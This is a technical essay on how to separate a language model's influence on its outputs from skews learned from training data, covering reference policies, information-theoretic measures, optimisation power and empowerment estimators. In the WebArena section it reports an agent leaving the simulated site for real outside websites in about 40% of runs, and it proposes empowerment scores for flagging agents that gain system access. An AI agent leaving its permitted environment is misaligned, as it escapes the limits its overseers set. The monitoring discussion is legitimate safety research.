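# Separating a language model's influence on its outputs from the statistics of its training data

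## What the measurement is for, and how training data misleads it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Researchers often want to know how far a model shapes its output, or what happens afterwards, and how far the output only repeats regularities the model learned from its training data. A model's outputs are far from random even when the model isn't steering towards any outcome, so a comparison with pure chance will find a pattern in almost any model, and a researcher can mistake that pattern for influence. Researchers usually address this by comparing the model with a more informative baseline than chance. There are several such baselines, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

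### From tokens to policies

A model handles text as *tokens*: words, fragments of words, single characters or digits, all from a fixed vocabulary. The network reads the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Everything that precedes the output under study is its *history*, which includes both the prompt and the tokens the model has already produced. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole sequence as the product of these steps:

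$$P(x) = \prod_{t} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. If a model gives "1" a probability of 0.2 and then, with "1" in place, gives "7" a probability of 0.5, its answer begins with "17" one time in ten. Each token drawn joins the history for every later token, so the model's output becomes part of its input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have recently made significant gains by letting systems generate intermediate steps before a final answer. By the time such a system gives its final answer, much of the history is text that the model wrote.

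Developers build a model in stages, starting from an *untrained model*, which has the full architecture but randomly initialised weights. In *pretraining*, they adjust the weights on a very large corpus so that the model gives more probability to the actual next token. This produces the *pretrained-only model*, also called the base model. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on smaller and more selective material, such as requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning). In *reinforcement learning*, which developers usually apply as a late form of fine-tuning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more probable.

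Lambert shows the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The fine-tuned model Tülu 3 405B answers in two sentences and stops.

The word *policy* comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A language model fits the definition if we treat the history as the situation and the output as the action. Researchers use the word mostly for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can select outputs based on their results. In pretraining, the model only predicts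 text that its outputs cannot affect.

The policy includes the sampling settings as well as the weights. One of these settings is temperature, and lowering it makes the model sample the most likely tokens more often. Suppose a model assigns 12% probability to the token "7" and less to every other token. It outputs "7" in 12% of samples at temperature one and in all of them at temperature zero, so the same weights give a different policy at each temperature.

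### What "influence" can mean

A researcher who asks about a model's influence on its outputs may have any of three questions in mind.

One question is whether the output changes when the history changes. The working thermostat passes this test, and a thermostat with its switch jammed on fails it. The *fixed skew* is the part of a non-uniform output distribution that stays the same for every history, and the *responsiveness* is the part that changes with the history.

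Another question is whether a particular stage of training changed the output. Engineers often ask this. When they fine-tune a model on human preferences, they usually penalize the distance between the current policy and the model they started from, and Lambert describes a good deal of research on how best to use a limited amount of distance.

The researcher may instead care about the output's consequences, such as whether it changes the text that follows, the user's next message, or the contents of a file. The *outcome*, meaning the thing whose distribution the researcher measures, is then one of those consequences rather than the output itself.

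These questions can have different answers. The jammed thermostat depends on nothing and still heats the room. A model that writes careful, prompt-specific notes into a log that nobody opens depends heavily on its history but changes nothing outside the log. We can't tell from either case whether fine-tuning contributed to the behavior.

Researchers looking for side effects want to know the consequences of a model's outputs, while those looking for goals want to know whether the outputs push outcomes in a consistent direction. An experiment of the second kind, on very small transformers, drew attention to the problem with training data. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested for self-recognition, meaning whether a model's output distribution changes when the history is *on-policy* text, which the model itself generated, instead of *off-policy* text from any other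 source. They also tested for planning by giving models open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampling fifty answers to each. The fine-tuned model settled on one topic far more often than its base model did.

That planning result shows how the confusion can arise. A model that writes about the same food nearly every time may have settled on the topic before its first word, or it may have a fixed skew towards that food. Counting topics can't distinguish these explanations. Asvin G. and Lindsey got better evidence of planning from a further test, in which they forced the answer to begin on a different topic and the fine-tuned model became less certain about the words that followed.

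### An excess of sevens

In an invented example, users ask a model for a random digit from 0 to 9, and the model outputs 7 in 40% of cases. This is four times the chance rate of 10%, so the choice looks purposeful.

But people favour 7 as well. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) cites pooled psychological surveys of 1,770 people, 28.4% of whom chose 7 as the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Human writing presumably reflects some of this preference, and a model that predicts human writing would reproduce it without any purpose.

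Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, reached roughly this conclusion after sending 75,600 requests for a random number to six models in seven languages. The models repeatedly favoured a few numbers, which varied with the language of the prompt. Coronado-Blázquez attributes this to biases in the training data. That explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare any model with its own base model, so it cannot separate the effects of the pretraining corpus from those of fine-tuning.

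West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, made that comparison using Llama 3.1 and requests for an integer from 0 to 10. The base models gave 7 slightly more often than any other number. Fine-tuning made the preference far stronger, and Meta's fine-tuned version gave 7 most of the time. Ansari computed the probabilities exactly instead of sampling, and covered more models. For the range 1 to 10, 7 was the most likely answer in 11 of 16 base-model conditions and in 28 of 33 fine-tuned ones. The median distance from a uniform distribution, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make all ten numbers equally likely, was 0.19 for base models and 0.74 for fine-tuned models. The models Ansari tested are small (8 billion parameters at most) and nearly all the results come from one prompt, but the difference between base and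 fine-tuned models is in the same direction as in West and Potts.

So the real preference for 7 seems to begin in pretraining and grow in fine-tuning. This allows two opposite mistakes.

The 40% belongs to the policy in a literal sense, because the policy is whatever rule produces the outputs. But the gap between 40% and 10% isn't evidence that the model is responding to its situation or aiming at something, because a frequency copied from the training data would produce the same gap.

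The other error is to subtract a habit the model really learned as if it were only a statistic of the training data. Ansari reports an example. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave 17 a probability of 0.031, slightly below the uniform value of 0.033. The fine-tuned version gave it 0.9996. Someone who subtracts the steady preference for 17 as background removes almost everything that fine-tuning did to this answer. The same error would be more serious with a model that developers had fine-tuned to recommend one company's product in every reply. That recommendation is entirely a fixed skew, so the subtraction would remove the kind of influence an auditor would want to find.

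Attributing a model's preference for certain numbers to "data" is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning uses data too. A model fine-tuned on examples of polite answers may also have learned a human preference for certain numbers from them. Ansari raises this possibility but does not test it.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Most measurements of influence use three quantities from information theory. All three are measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural and in *bits* when it has base 2; one bit is 0.693 nats.

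*Entropy* is the average uncertainty of a distribution:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, or 0.69 nats, and a uniform choice among ten digits has 2.30 nats. If the invented model spreads its remaining 60% evenly over the other nine digits, it has 1.99 nats, so its preference for 7 removes about 0.31 nats of uncertainty. Real models can be much more certain. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of the next-token distribution in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and found a median of 0.02 nats on the model's own chat answers, against 1.74 nats on web text, about the same as a choice among six equally likely tokens. That gap alone would be weak evidence of self-recognition, because chat answers may be easier to predict than web pages. So they had five models read one another's answers to the same questions, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

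*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two distributions. It is the average log-ratio between them, taken under the first:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. From the invented model to the uniform distribution, it is 0.31 nats. This equals the drop in entropy, as it always does when the second distribution is uniform. With the uniform distribution first, the divergence is 0.23 nats, so the order matters. The choice of $Q$ also matters, because it determines how much of what the model learned from its training data is included. If $Q$ is uniform, the divergence includes every regularity the model has learned, whereas if $Q$ is the base model, it includes only the changes since pretraining.

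*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For a history $X$ and an output $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy of the output once the history is known. Compare two invented models, and record only whether the output is 7. One gives 7 in 40% of cases after every history. The other gives it in 80% of cases after half of the histories and never after the rest. Their overall rates are both 40%, and a simple tally of outputs could not tell them apart. The mutual information between history and output is zero for the constant model and 0.42 nats for the variable one.

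This makes mutual information a good detector of responsiveness, but the responsiveness can still come from the training data, which contains patterns in what follows what as well as in what is common. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in a row, the fine-tuned models avoided repeats. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeats, whereas truly random sequences most often had three. Each output clearly depended on the earlier ones, but people also avoid repeats when they try to look random, so this dependence may well be another human habit that the models learned in training.

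### Five policies to compare with

Every measurement of influence uses a *reference policy*, which a researcher substitutes for the model to show what would have happened without that influence. Researchers have five main options, each suited to a different question.

- **Replayed outputs** are outputs that the model gave to other histories, which the researcher places after this one to learn whether the match between output and history matters (a *shuffled-history control*).
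- **Random tokens** show how far the model's outputs, or their effects, differ from those of noise.
- **An untrained model** shows what all the training together added to the bare architecture.
- **The pretrained-only model** shows what fine-tuning changed.
- **A null action**, such as a fixed neutral token or silence, shows what the output brought about compared with doing nothing.

If the model in the earlier example gives 7 in 40% of cases after every history, replayed outputs contain 7 as often as the originals, so the difference is zero. If its base model gave 7 in 20% of cases, the difference from the base model is 20 percentage points. The difference from random draws from the ten digits is 30 points. An untrained model would probably give results close to the random draws, although its arbitrary starting weights can favour some tokens over others.

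Each of these figures is correct, but using one to answer the wrong question leads to an error. A researcher who measures the effect of fine-tuning by comparing with random digits credits fine-tuning with 10 points that came from pretraining. Comparing with replayed outputs instead would subtract all 20 points that fine-tuning added. The null action gives no figure here, because silence contains no digit. It is useful only when something happens after the answer, such as a user betting on the number.

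## Choosing a measure of influence

Running a reference policy in the model's place produces a *reference distribution*, the probabilities that the outputs or outcomes would have without the influence. Every measure of influence contains such a distribution, even when the formula doesn't show it. The researcher chooses the distribution for some measures, but for others it is part of the definition, where it is easy to overlook.

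### Optimisation power

Optimisation power has an explicit reference. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed it to quantify how strongly a mind, or any process that resembles one, pushes the world towards preferred outcomes. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a probability for each of them in the absence of optimisation. The power is the default probability of doing at least this well, converted to bits:

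$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

Suppose there are eight outcomes, all equally likely by default, and a process achieves the second best. The default had a 2 in 8 chance of doing at least as well, so the optimisation power is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. A process that picks among the eight at random still averages 1.09 bits, because every outcome except the worst has a positive score. The baseline for optimisation power averaged over many outputs should therefore be the default policy's own average, not zero.

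The default matters just as much for language models. In the example of the invented model that favours 7, suppose the ranking puts 7 first. An answer of 7 then has 3.3 bits of optimisation power if the default is ten equally likely digits, but 2.3 bits if the default is a base model that answers 7 in 20% of cases. The one-bit difference comes from the base model's preference for 7, which it learned in pretraining.

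Yudkowsky noted that when people judge a solution, they assume a basic level of intelligence. They give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even though a random generator would almost never produce it. In effect, they use a stricter baseline than random output, as a comparison with a base model does.

Yudkowsky also considered a coin that always lands heads. If heads is the preferred side, thirty heads in a row have 30 bits of optimisation power, measured against a fair coin. But "it always lands heads" predicts the flips just as well as supposing that the coin wants heads. He treats something as an optimiser only if no simpler description predicts its results as well, so a high score alone isn't enough.

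A reader of the post raised a related problem. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring by default. To infer influence from an improbable result, we also need to know how probable the result would be with that influence.

### The dispute over the default

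*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a blog post that reviews several proposals, treats the default distribution as either our beliefs about the outcome if we don't act, or the result of some default action. A commenter objected that working out the default is the entire problem. Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, so a taco should count as more optimisation in the desert. The formula reflects this difference only through the default probabilities, and it doesn't provide a way to find them. The commenter was also uneasy about measuring a fact about the world with probabilities that describe somebody's knowledge of it.

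Others replied that Yudkowsky intended the measure to be relative to a prior. It expresses how surprising a result would be to someone who believed that nothing was optimising. In one reply's example, a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without a robot. If the robot tidies it, the optimisation power is 11 bits. Learning how the robot works doesn't reduce this figure, because it depends on what would happen without the robot. Someone could also establish this default by experiment, setting up the same messy room twice and leaving the robot out once.

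For work on language models, I find the reply more useful than the objection, because researchers can run the model's replacement and record what happens. But part of the objection still holds, because "without the robot" has an obvious meaning, while "without the influence" could refer to any of the five reference policies.

Counting all outcomes equally doesn't avoid the choice either. Another commenter imagined a list of outcomes that included a vast number of ways for the laws of physics to break. If every outcome has equal weight and the ranking puts unbroken physics first, anything that doesn't break those laws looks like an extraordinary optimiser.

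*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes how to get the default from a policy instead. The researcher picks a reference agent, possibly one that always takes a null action, and runs it in the same environment from the same starting conditions. This gives a probability for every state at every time step. The researcher still has to choose the time step, and this choice affects the score of an agent that makes things worse before making them better.

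The writers of the 2023 post later tried to settle what a measure of optimisation should look like by listing seven conditions. Six are formal:

- The score should vary continuously.
- It should stay the same if someone multiplies all the utilities by a positive constant.
- It should stay the same if someone adds a constant to all of them.
- It should be zero when expected utility equals that of the default.
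- It should rise whenever expected utility rises.
- It should be linear, so that the score of a mixture of two outcome distributions is the same mixture of their scores.

The remaining condition is informal. The measure should be interesting and not weird, which rules out restating expected utility under another name.

They then proved that a measure satisfies the six formal conditions only if it is expected utility, shifted and rescaled so that the default scores zero. They concluded that all seven conditions probably can't hold at once. The theorem itself shows only that the six are compatible and leave little room for a new measure, while the conflict with the seventh is a matter of judgement.

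Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six criteria. For example, the random process above has exactly the same expected utility as the default, yet it averages 1.09 bits. Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up linearity instead. It is the smallest KL divergence from the default that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the action being scored, so an action that disturbs the world greatly for a small benefit gets a low score. Like all the other proposals considered, it still needs a default distribution.

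### Separating responsiveness from fixed skew

All these measures also need a ranking of outcomes, and researchers studying a language model often have no idea what ranking to use. They can still measure how far its outputs are from a reference. Let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability that the policy gives output $y$ after history $h$, let $\bar\pi(y)$ be the average of those probabilities over histories, and let $r(y)$ be any reference that ignores the history. For a single output,

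$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{r(y)} = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\bar\pi(y)} + \log\frac{\bar\pi(y)}{r(y)}$$

because $\bar\pi(y)$ cancels on the right. Averaging both sides over the histories, and over the outputs that the policy gives after each, produces

$$\mathbb{E}_h\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,r\big) = I(Y;H) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,r)$$

Information theorists sometimes call this relation the golden formula (Yang, Collins and colleagues, 2017, *Beta-Beta Bounds*). The left side is the model's total distance from the reference $r$. The mutual information on the right is the responsiveness. The last term is the fixed skew, which is how far the model's average output is from $r$.

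Only the last term contains $r$, so changing the history-free reference changes how much fixed skew the score includes but doesn't affect the responsiveness. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $r$ equals $\bar\pi$. So the model's own average output is the history-free reference that gives the lowest score. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), a paper on decision theory, includes a proof that no other reference reaches this minimum.

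The mutual information between prompts and answers implicitly compares the model with a reference, which is its own average answer. This comparison sets the fixed skew to zero.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It has two equally likely histories and a vocabulary of four tokens. The pretrained model gives the same token probabilities after both histories. Tuning swaps the probabilities of the first two tokens after the second history.

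| Model and history | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, either history | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Tuned, first history | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Tuned, second history | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Each row has an entropy of 1.75 bits, and a uniform choice among four tokens has 2 bits, so both models are 0.25 bits from uniform random tokens. The tuned model's average output is (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8), with an entropy of 1.811 bits, so its responsiveness is 1.811 − 1.75 = 0.061 bits. The tuned model's divergence from the pretrained model is zero after the first history and 0.25 bits after the second, for an average of 0.125 bits.

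| Reference | Tuned model: responsiveness | Tuned model: fixed skew | Tuned model: total | Pretrained model: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random tokens | 0.061 | 0.189 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The model's own average output | 0.061 | 0 | 0.061 | 0 |
| The pretrained model | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0 |

With random tokens as the reference, the two models score the same, so fine-tuning seems to have done nothing. With the model's own average output as the reference, fine-tuning seems to have added 0.061 bits, about half of what the direct comparison with the pretrained model shows. The figure is lower because fine-tuning also changed the average output, lowering the first token's probability from 1/2 to 3/8 and raising the second's from 1/4 to 3/8. Subtracting the tuned model's average removes that change along with everything the model had copied from its corpus.

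The split also depends on which histories the researcher samples. If the first history comes up 90% of the time instead of half the time, the responsiveness drops from 0.061 to 0.022 bits and the fixed skew relative to random tokens rises to 0.228, even though the model is the same. A responsiveness figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts used to measure it.

The identity holds only for references that don't depend on the history. Pretrained models do respond to the history, so researchers compare the fine-tuned model with the base model after each history separately. The resulting divergence can be lower than the responsiveness. For example, if fine-tuning changed nothing, the divergence is zero, however strongly both models respond to their prompts.

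### Empowerment

*Empowerment* is the information that an agent's actions carry about future states of its surroundings, whereas the scores so far concern the outputs themselves. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, trace it to Klyubin and colleagues, who in 2005 defined it as the maximum mutual information between a sequence of actions and the observation that follows, taken over all ways of choosing the actions. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank because it can reach more places.

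To measure a particular model's influence, we drop the maximum and use the actions the model actually takes. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) calls the quantity with the maximum *potential empowerment* and the quantity for a given policy *effective empowerment*. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, and Garg and colleagues warn that it may be far lower. For example, a driver with a full tank who always takes the same road has high potential empowerment but little effective empowerment.

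Abel and colleagues also define *plasticity*, which is influence in the other direction, from an agent's observations to its actions. This is close to what responsiveness measures. In a conversation, the user and the model influence each other, so the mutual information between all the user's messages and all the model's messages mixes the two influences. *Directed information*, an older quantity that Abel and colleagues generalise, separates them. To measure the model's influence on the user, a researcher calculates how much information the model's messages so far provide about the user's next message beyond what the user's own earlier messages provide, then adds this up over all turns. A conservation law guarantees that the totals for the two directions add up to the full mutual information.

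### Estimating empowerment from text

The main attempt to measure empowerment in language models comes from Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They study agents, meaning models that act over many steps in a game, a website or a set of software tools. Their measure is the effective kind:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)}\right]$$

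Here $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ is the action, and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. The expectation runs over states, actions and futures that occur under the policy. The reference is in the denominator, which expands to

$$P(s_* \mid s_t) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,P(s_* \mid s_t, a)$$

Effective empowerment compares what followed the agent's action with the distribution of futures that would result if the agent drew its action afresh from its usual behaviour in that state.

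In a small game, a researcher can estimate these probabilities by counting. Counting fails with text because the same state can have many descriptions, so "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different states. Song and colleagues' estimator, EELMA, uses a pretrained language model to convert descriptions and actions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. It then trains two scores by *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns to pick out the actual future from a batch that also includes futures from other runs.

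One score uses only the current observation $o$, and the other uses the observation and the action $a$. After training, they approximate

$$\log\frac{P(o_* \mid o)}{P(o_*)} + C_2(o) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{P(o_* \mid o, a)}{P(o_*)} + C_1(o,a)$$

where $o_*$ is the later observation and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are leftover errors. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels $P(o_*)$ and leaves the log-ratio in the definition, plus $C_1 - C_2$. Averaging over the recorded runs gives the estimate.

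The leftover errors vanish only with perfect training and an unlimited number of alternatives in each batch. Otherwise the estimate has a bias of unknown size and direction. True empowerment is never negative, but EELMA's estimates sometimes are, which is a sign of this bias. A bias that leaves the estimate positive would be harder to notice.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two games where they could also calculate empowerment directly. In Gridworld, an agent moves among boxes on a small grid, and in the Tower of Hanoi it moves disks between rods. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, direct counting was off by 0.30 bits in Gridworld and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA was off by 0.05 and 0.13. This is good evidence that the estimator works in small worlds with known states.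 Changes to the agents also had sensible effects. For example, when agents in Gridworld were not told to reason before acting, their empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, and their rewards fell too.

Realistic tasks have no known true value of empowerment to compare with, so Song and colleagues checked whether empowerment rises with task performance. They tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Empowerment and reward had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites. The relationship was flat on the fourth, a shop where the tasks also required reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but the best of five simpler measures, which included the variety of pages visited, reached 0.16.

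The individual results are more mixed than the correlations on the three sites suggest. On the Reddit site, GPT-4o-mini had slightly higher estimated empowerment than o3 (0.42 bits against 0.39) but completed 5 of 106 tasks, while o3 completed 18 of 105. Qwen2.5-32B also had high estimated empowerment there but did poorly on the tasks. In about 40% of its runs, it left the simulated site for outside pages such as the real Reddit, which increased the variety of states it reached. It was affecting where it ended up, but not in a way that helped with the task.

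Customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where agents call software tools, showed a different failure. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74. On retail tasks, where the models passed at most 7% of the time, smaller models had more of it. They invented many kinds of invalid tool call, and the calls produced different error messages. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the same quantity in a way that explains this result:

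$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

Here $A$ is the action and $S'$ is the state that follows it. The first term is large when the agent reaches many different states, and the second is small when each action has a predictable result. Varied mistakes that produce predictable error messages make the first term large and the second small.

The most suggestive result for safety work comes from a version of a WebArena site where the agent had to find a username and password and log in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials averaged 0.268 bits of estimated empowerment, against −0.094 for invalid ones, though neither step earned a reward. An estimator like this might help flag moments when an agent gains access to more of a system. The negative average also shows that the estimator's bias is large enough to matter at this scale.

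### What the agent's average behaviour leaves out

Because effective empowerment compares an agent with its own average behaviour, an agent that always does the same thing scores zero. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the general form of this limit. The information an action carries about the future can't exceed the entropy of the action:

$$I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t) \le H(a_t \mid s_t)$$

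The limit is severe for a fine-tuned model if we treat each token as an action. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a median token entropy of 0.02 nats on a model's own chat answers, so half of the tokens in those answers could have at most 0.02 nats of effective empowerment each, whatever their consequences. Treating whole answers as actions raises the limit, unless the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

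Suppose users buy a product 30% of the time when an assistant recommends it and 5% of the time otherwise. If the assistant recommends the product in half of its conversations, chosen at random, it has an effective empowerment of 0.085 bits over purchases. If it recommends the product in every conversation, its effective empowerment is zero, although it causes twice as many extra purchases.

The golden formula also applies here, with actions in place of histories and outcomes in place of outputs. If the reference is an assistant that never recommends the product, the average divergence of purchases from that reference equals empowerment plus the divergence of the average purchase rate. The assistant that recommends half the time scores 0.085 + 0.148 = 0.234 bits (the terms are rounded), and the one that always recommends scores 0 + 0.467 bits. With this reference from outside the assistant's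 own behaviour, the assistant that always recommends correctly gets the higher score. Its entire score comes from the divergence of the average purchase rate, which empowerment omits.

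## Measuring the skew that training data puts into outputs

An assistant may recommend a product in every conversation because someone fine-tuned it to do so, or because its corpus mentions that product far more often than any rival. Either cause produces a fixed skew. To tell the two causes apart, a researcher needs to know how large a skew the data alone would produce.

### From counts to probabilities

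Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If a network could represent any function at all, the prediction with the lowest average penalty would be a ratio of counts, as Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, points out:

$$P(x_{k+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_k) = \frac{\text{count}(x_1, \dots, x_k, x_{k+1})}{\text{count}(x_1, \dots, x_k)}$$

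So training rewards a model for reproducing the proportions in which different tokens followed each history in the corpus.

Suppose a corpus contains 400 questions with two options, each ending in "Answer:" and a letter. The letter is A in 300 of them. A also appears in many other places, for example as the first word of a sentence. These counts are invented:

| What the history provides | "A" comes next | "B" comes next | Best prediction, A:B |
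|---|---|---|---|
| A question whose answer is A, then "Answer:" | 300 | 0 | 100:0 |
| A question whose answer is B, then "Answer:" | 0 | 100 | 0:100 |
| Only "Answer:" | 300 | 100 | 75:25 |
| Nothing | 4,000 | 500 | 89:11 |

With no preceding text, the best prediction for each token is its overall frequency in the corpus. After a few familiar tokens, it is how often the token follows them. If a user asks a question made of nonsense syllables, only "Answer:" matches anything in the corpus, so the best prediction is 75% A and 25% B. Its average penalty is 0.56 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Giving B zero probability would be worse than either, because the penalty would be infinite whenever B came next. At temperature one, the model therefore answers A three times in four, although nothing in the question favors A.

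A real network isn't a table of counts, so researchers have to test whether it falls back in this way. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked at the last step of the computation, where the network turns a vector into a score for every token. They found that a single direction in this vector space encodes overall token frequencies in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. The position of the model's vector along that direction gives a weight λ:

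$$P(w \mid \text{history}) \propto P_{\text{overall}}(w)^{\lambda} \, L(w)$$

Here $L(w)$ covers everything else the network computed. Overall frequencies count fully when λ is 1 and not at all when it is 0. On 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the text went on. λ stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, so the length of the text alone doesn't reduce it. When they joined two articles, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. The direction was missing from untrained models and appeared within a few thousand steps of training.

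This is good evidence that models fall back on overall frequencies when the history is uninformative. The equation itself proves little, because $L(w)$ is defined as whatever remains. The frequencies also came from a public corpus, the Pile, which may differ from the training data of some of these models.

### How far short-range word statistics predict outputs

*N-gram* statistics, which count sequences of *n* words or tokens, capture more than overall frequencies but less than a full understanding of the text. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) built 378 rules for predicting the next token from corpus counts. Each rule keeps, ignores or allows any substitute for each of the last seven tokens. For a small transformer trained on simple children's stories, the best rule had the same top prediction as the model in up to 79% of cases. On Wikipedia, the figure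 was 68%.

Those percentages are generous, because Nguyen chose the best rule for each prediction after seeing the model's prediction. A single rule fixed in advance, using the longest recent sequence found in the corpus, agreed with the model on the stories 57% of the time. Nguyen presents the rules as descriptions of the outputs, not explanations of how the network produces them.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 model checkpoints on sentences that were absent from the training data. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the preceding words explained up to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities that the models gave to the words in these sentences. During training, the models' predictions first resembled single-word frequencies, then two-word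 statistics, then the statistics of longer sequences.

Larger models matched the statistics of short word sequences less closely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports the same trend. The correlation with five-word statistics from Wikipedia was 0.57 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. Counts of short word sequences are therefore probably a weaker baseline for today's much larger models.

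Izzo compared the predictions of Pythia models with counts for the complete history, using strings from the models' training corpus and deliberately including many that occur more than once. The match was nearly perfect for 20% of the sample, but there was a long tail of large differences. The models did surprisingly badly on frequent histories with many possible continuations. A request for a random number also has many possible continuations, so the 75:25 in the table may be optimistic for that kind of prompt.

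### The Randomness Floor

Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, tried to measure the skew that remains when the prompt has no meaning. The measure, *entropic deviation*, is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, divided by the largest value it could have:

$$\mathrm{ED}(p) = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, u)}{\ln V} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln V}$$

Here $u$ is the uniform distribution and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The score is 0 for a uniform distribution and 1 when a single token has all the probability. Hryszko averaged the score over about 500 generated tokens per text and collected 31,200 texts from seven models at three temperatures.

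The main comparison covered fine-tuned versions of three transformers: Gemma-2 27B, Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama-3.3 70B. It also included Mamba2-2.7B, a base model that carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The ordinary prompts came from Wikipedia, news, fiction and code. The neutral prompts contain random characters as input to the model, which is different from replacing the model's output with random tokens.

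| Prompt | Average of the three transformers | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.268 | 0.540 |
| Nonsense syllables | 0.286 | 0.535 |
| A request for random tokens | 0.308 | 0.665 |
| A neutral opening, such as "The" | 0.312 | 0.659 |
| Empty | 0.314 | 0.704 |
| Ordinary text | 0.338 | 0.670 |

On average, the neutral prompts scored 87% to 89% as high as ordinary text for the transformers and 93% as high for Mamba2. The abstract gives 88–93% for transformers, but the 93% comes from Mamba2. Hryszko concludes that most of the skew is intrinsic to the weights.

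Qwen's scores with Wikipedia prompts also varied by language: 0.329 in English, 0.388 in Japanese, 0.395 in Chinese, 0.401 in Polish and 0.408 in Arabic. The tokenizer doesn't seem to explain this. English and Polish share the same 104,969 vocabulary entries, yet their scores differ by 0.072. The number of tokens per character had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the score, although five languages are too few for that to mean much. The amount of each language in Qwen's training data might matter, but Hryszko didn't test it.

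The design makes the word "intrinsic" hard to justify. Only the first generated token follows the neutral prompt alone. By the hundredth token, most of the context is text the model generated, which could be ordinary prose. Averaging over 500 tokens will therefore make the results from neutral and ordinary prompts look alike. All three of the main transformers were also fine-tuned, so the skew can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

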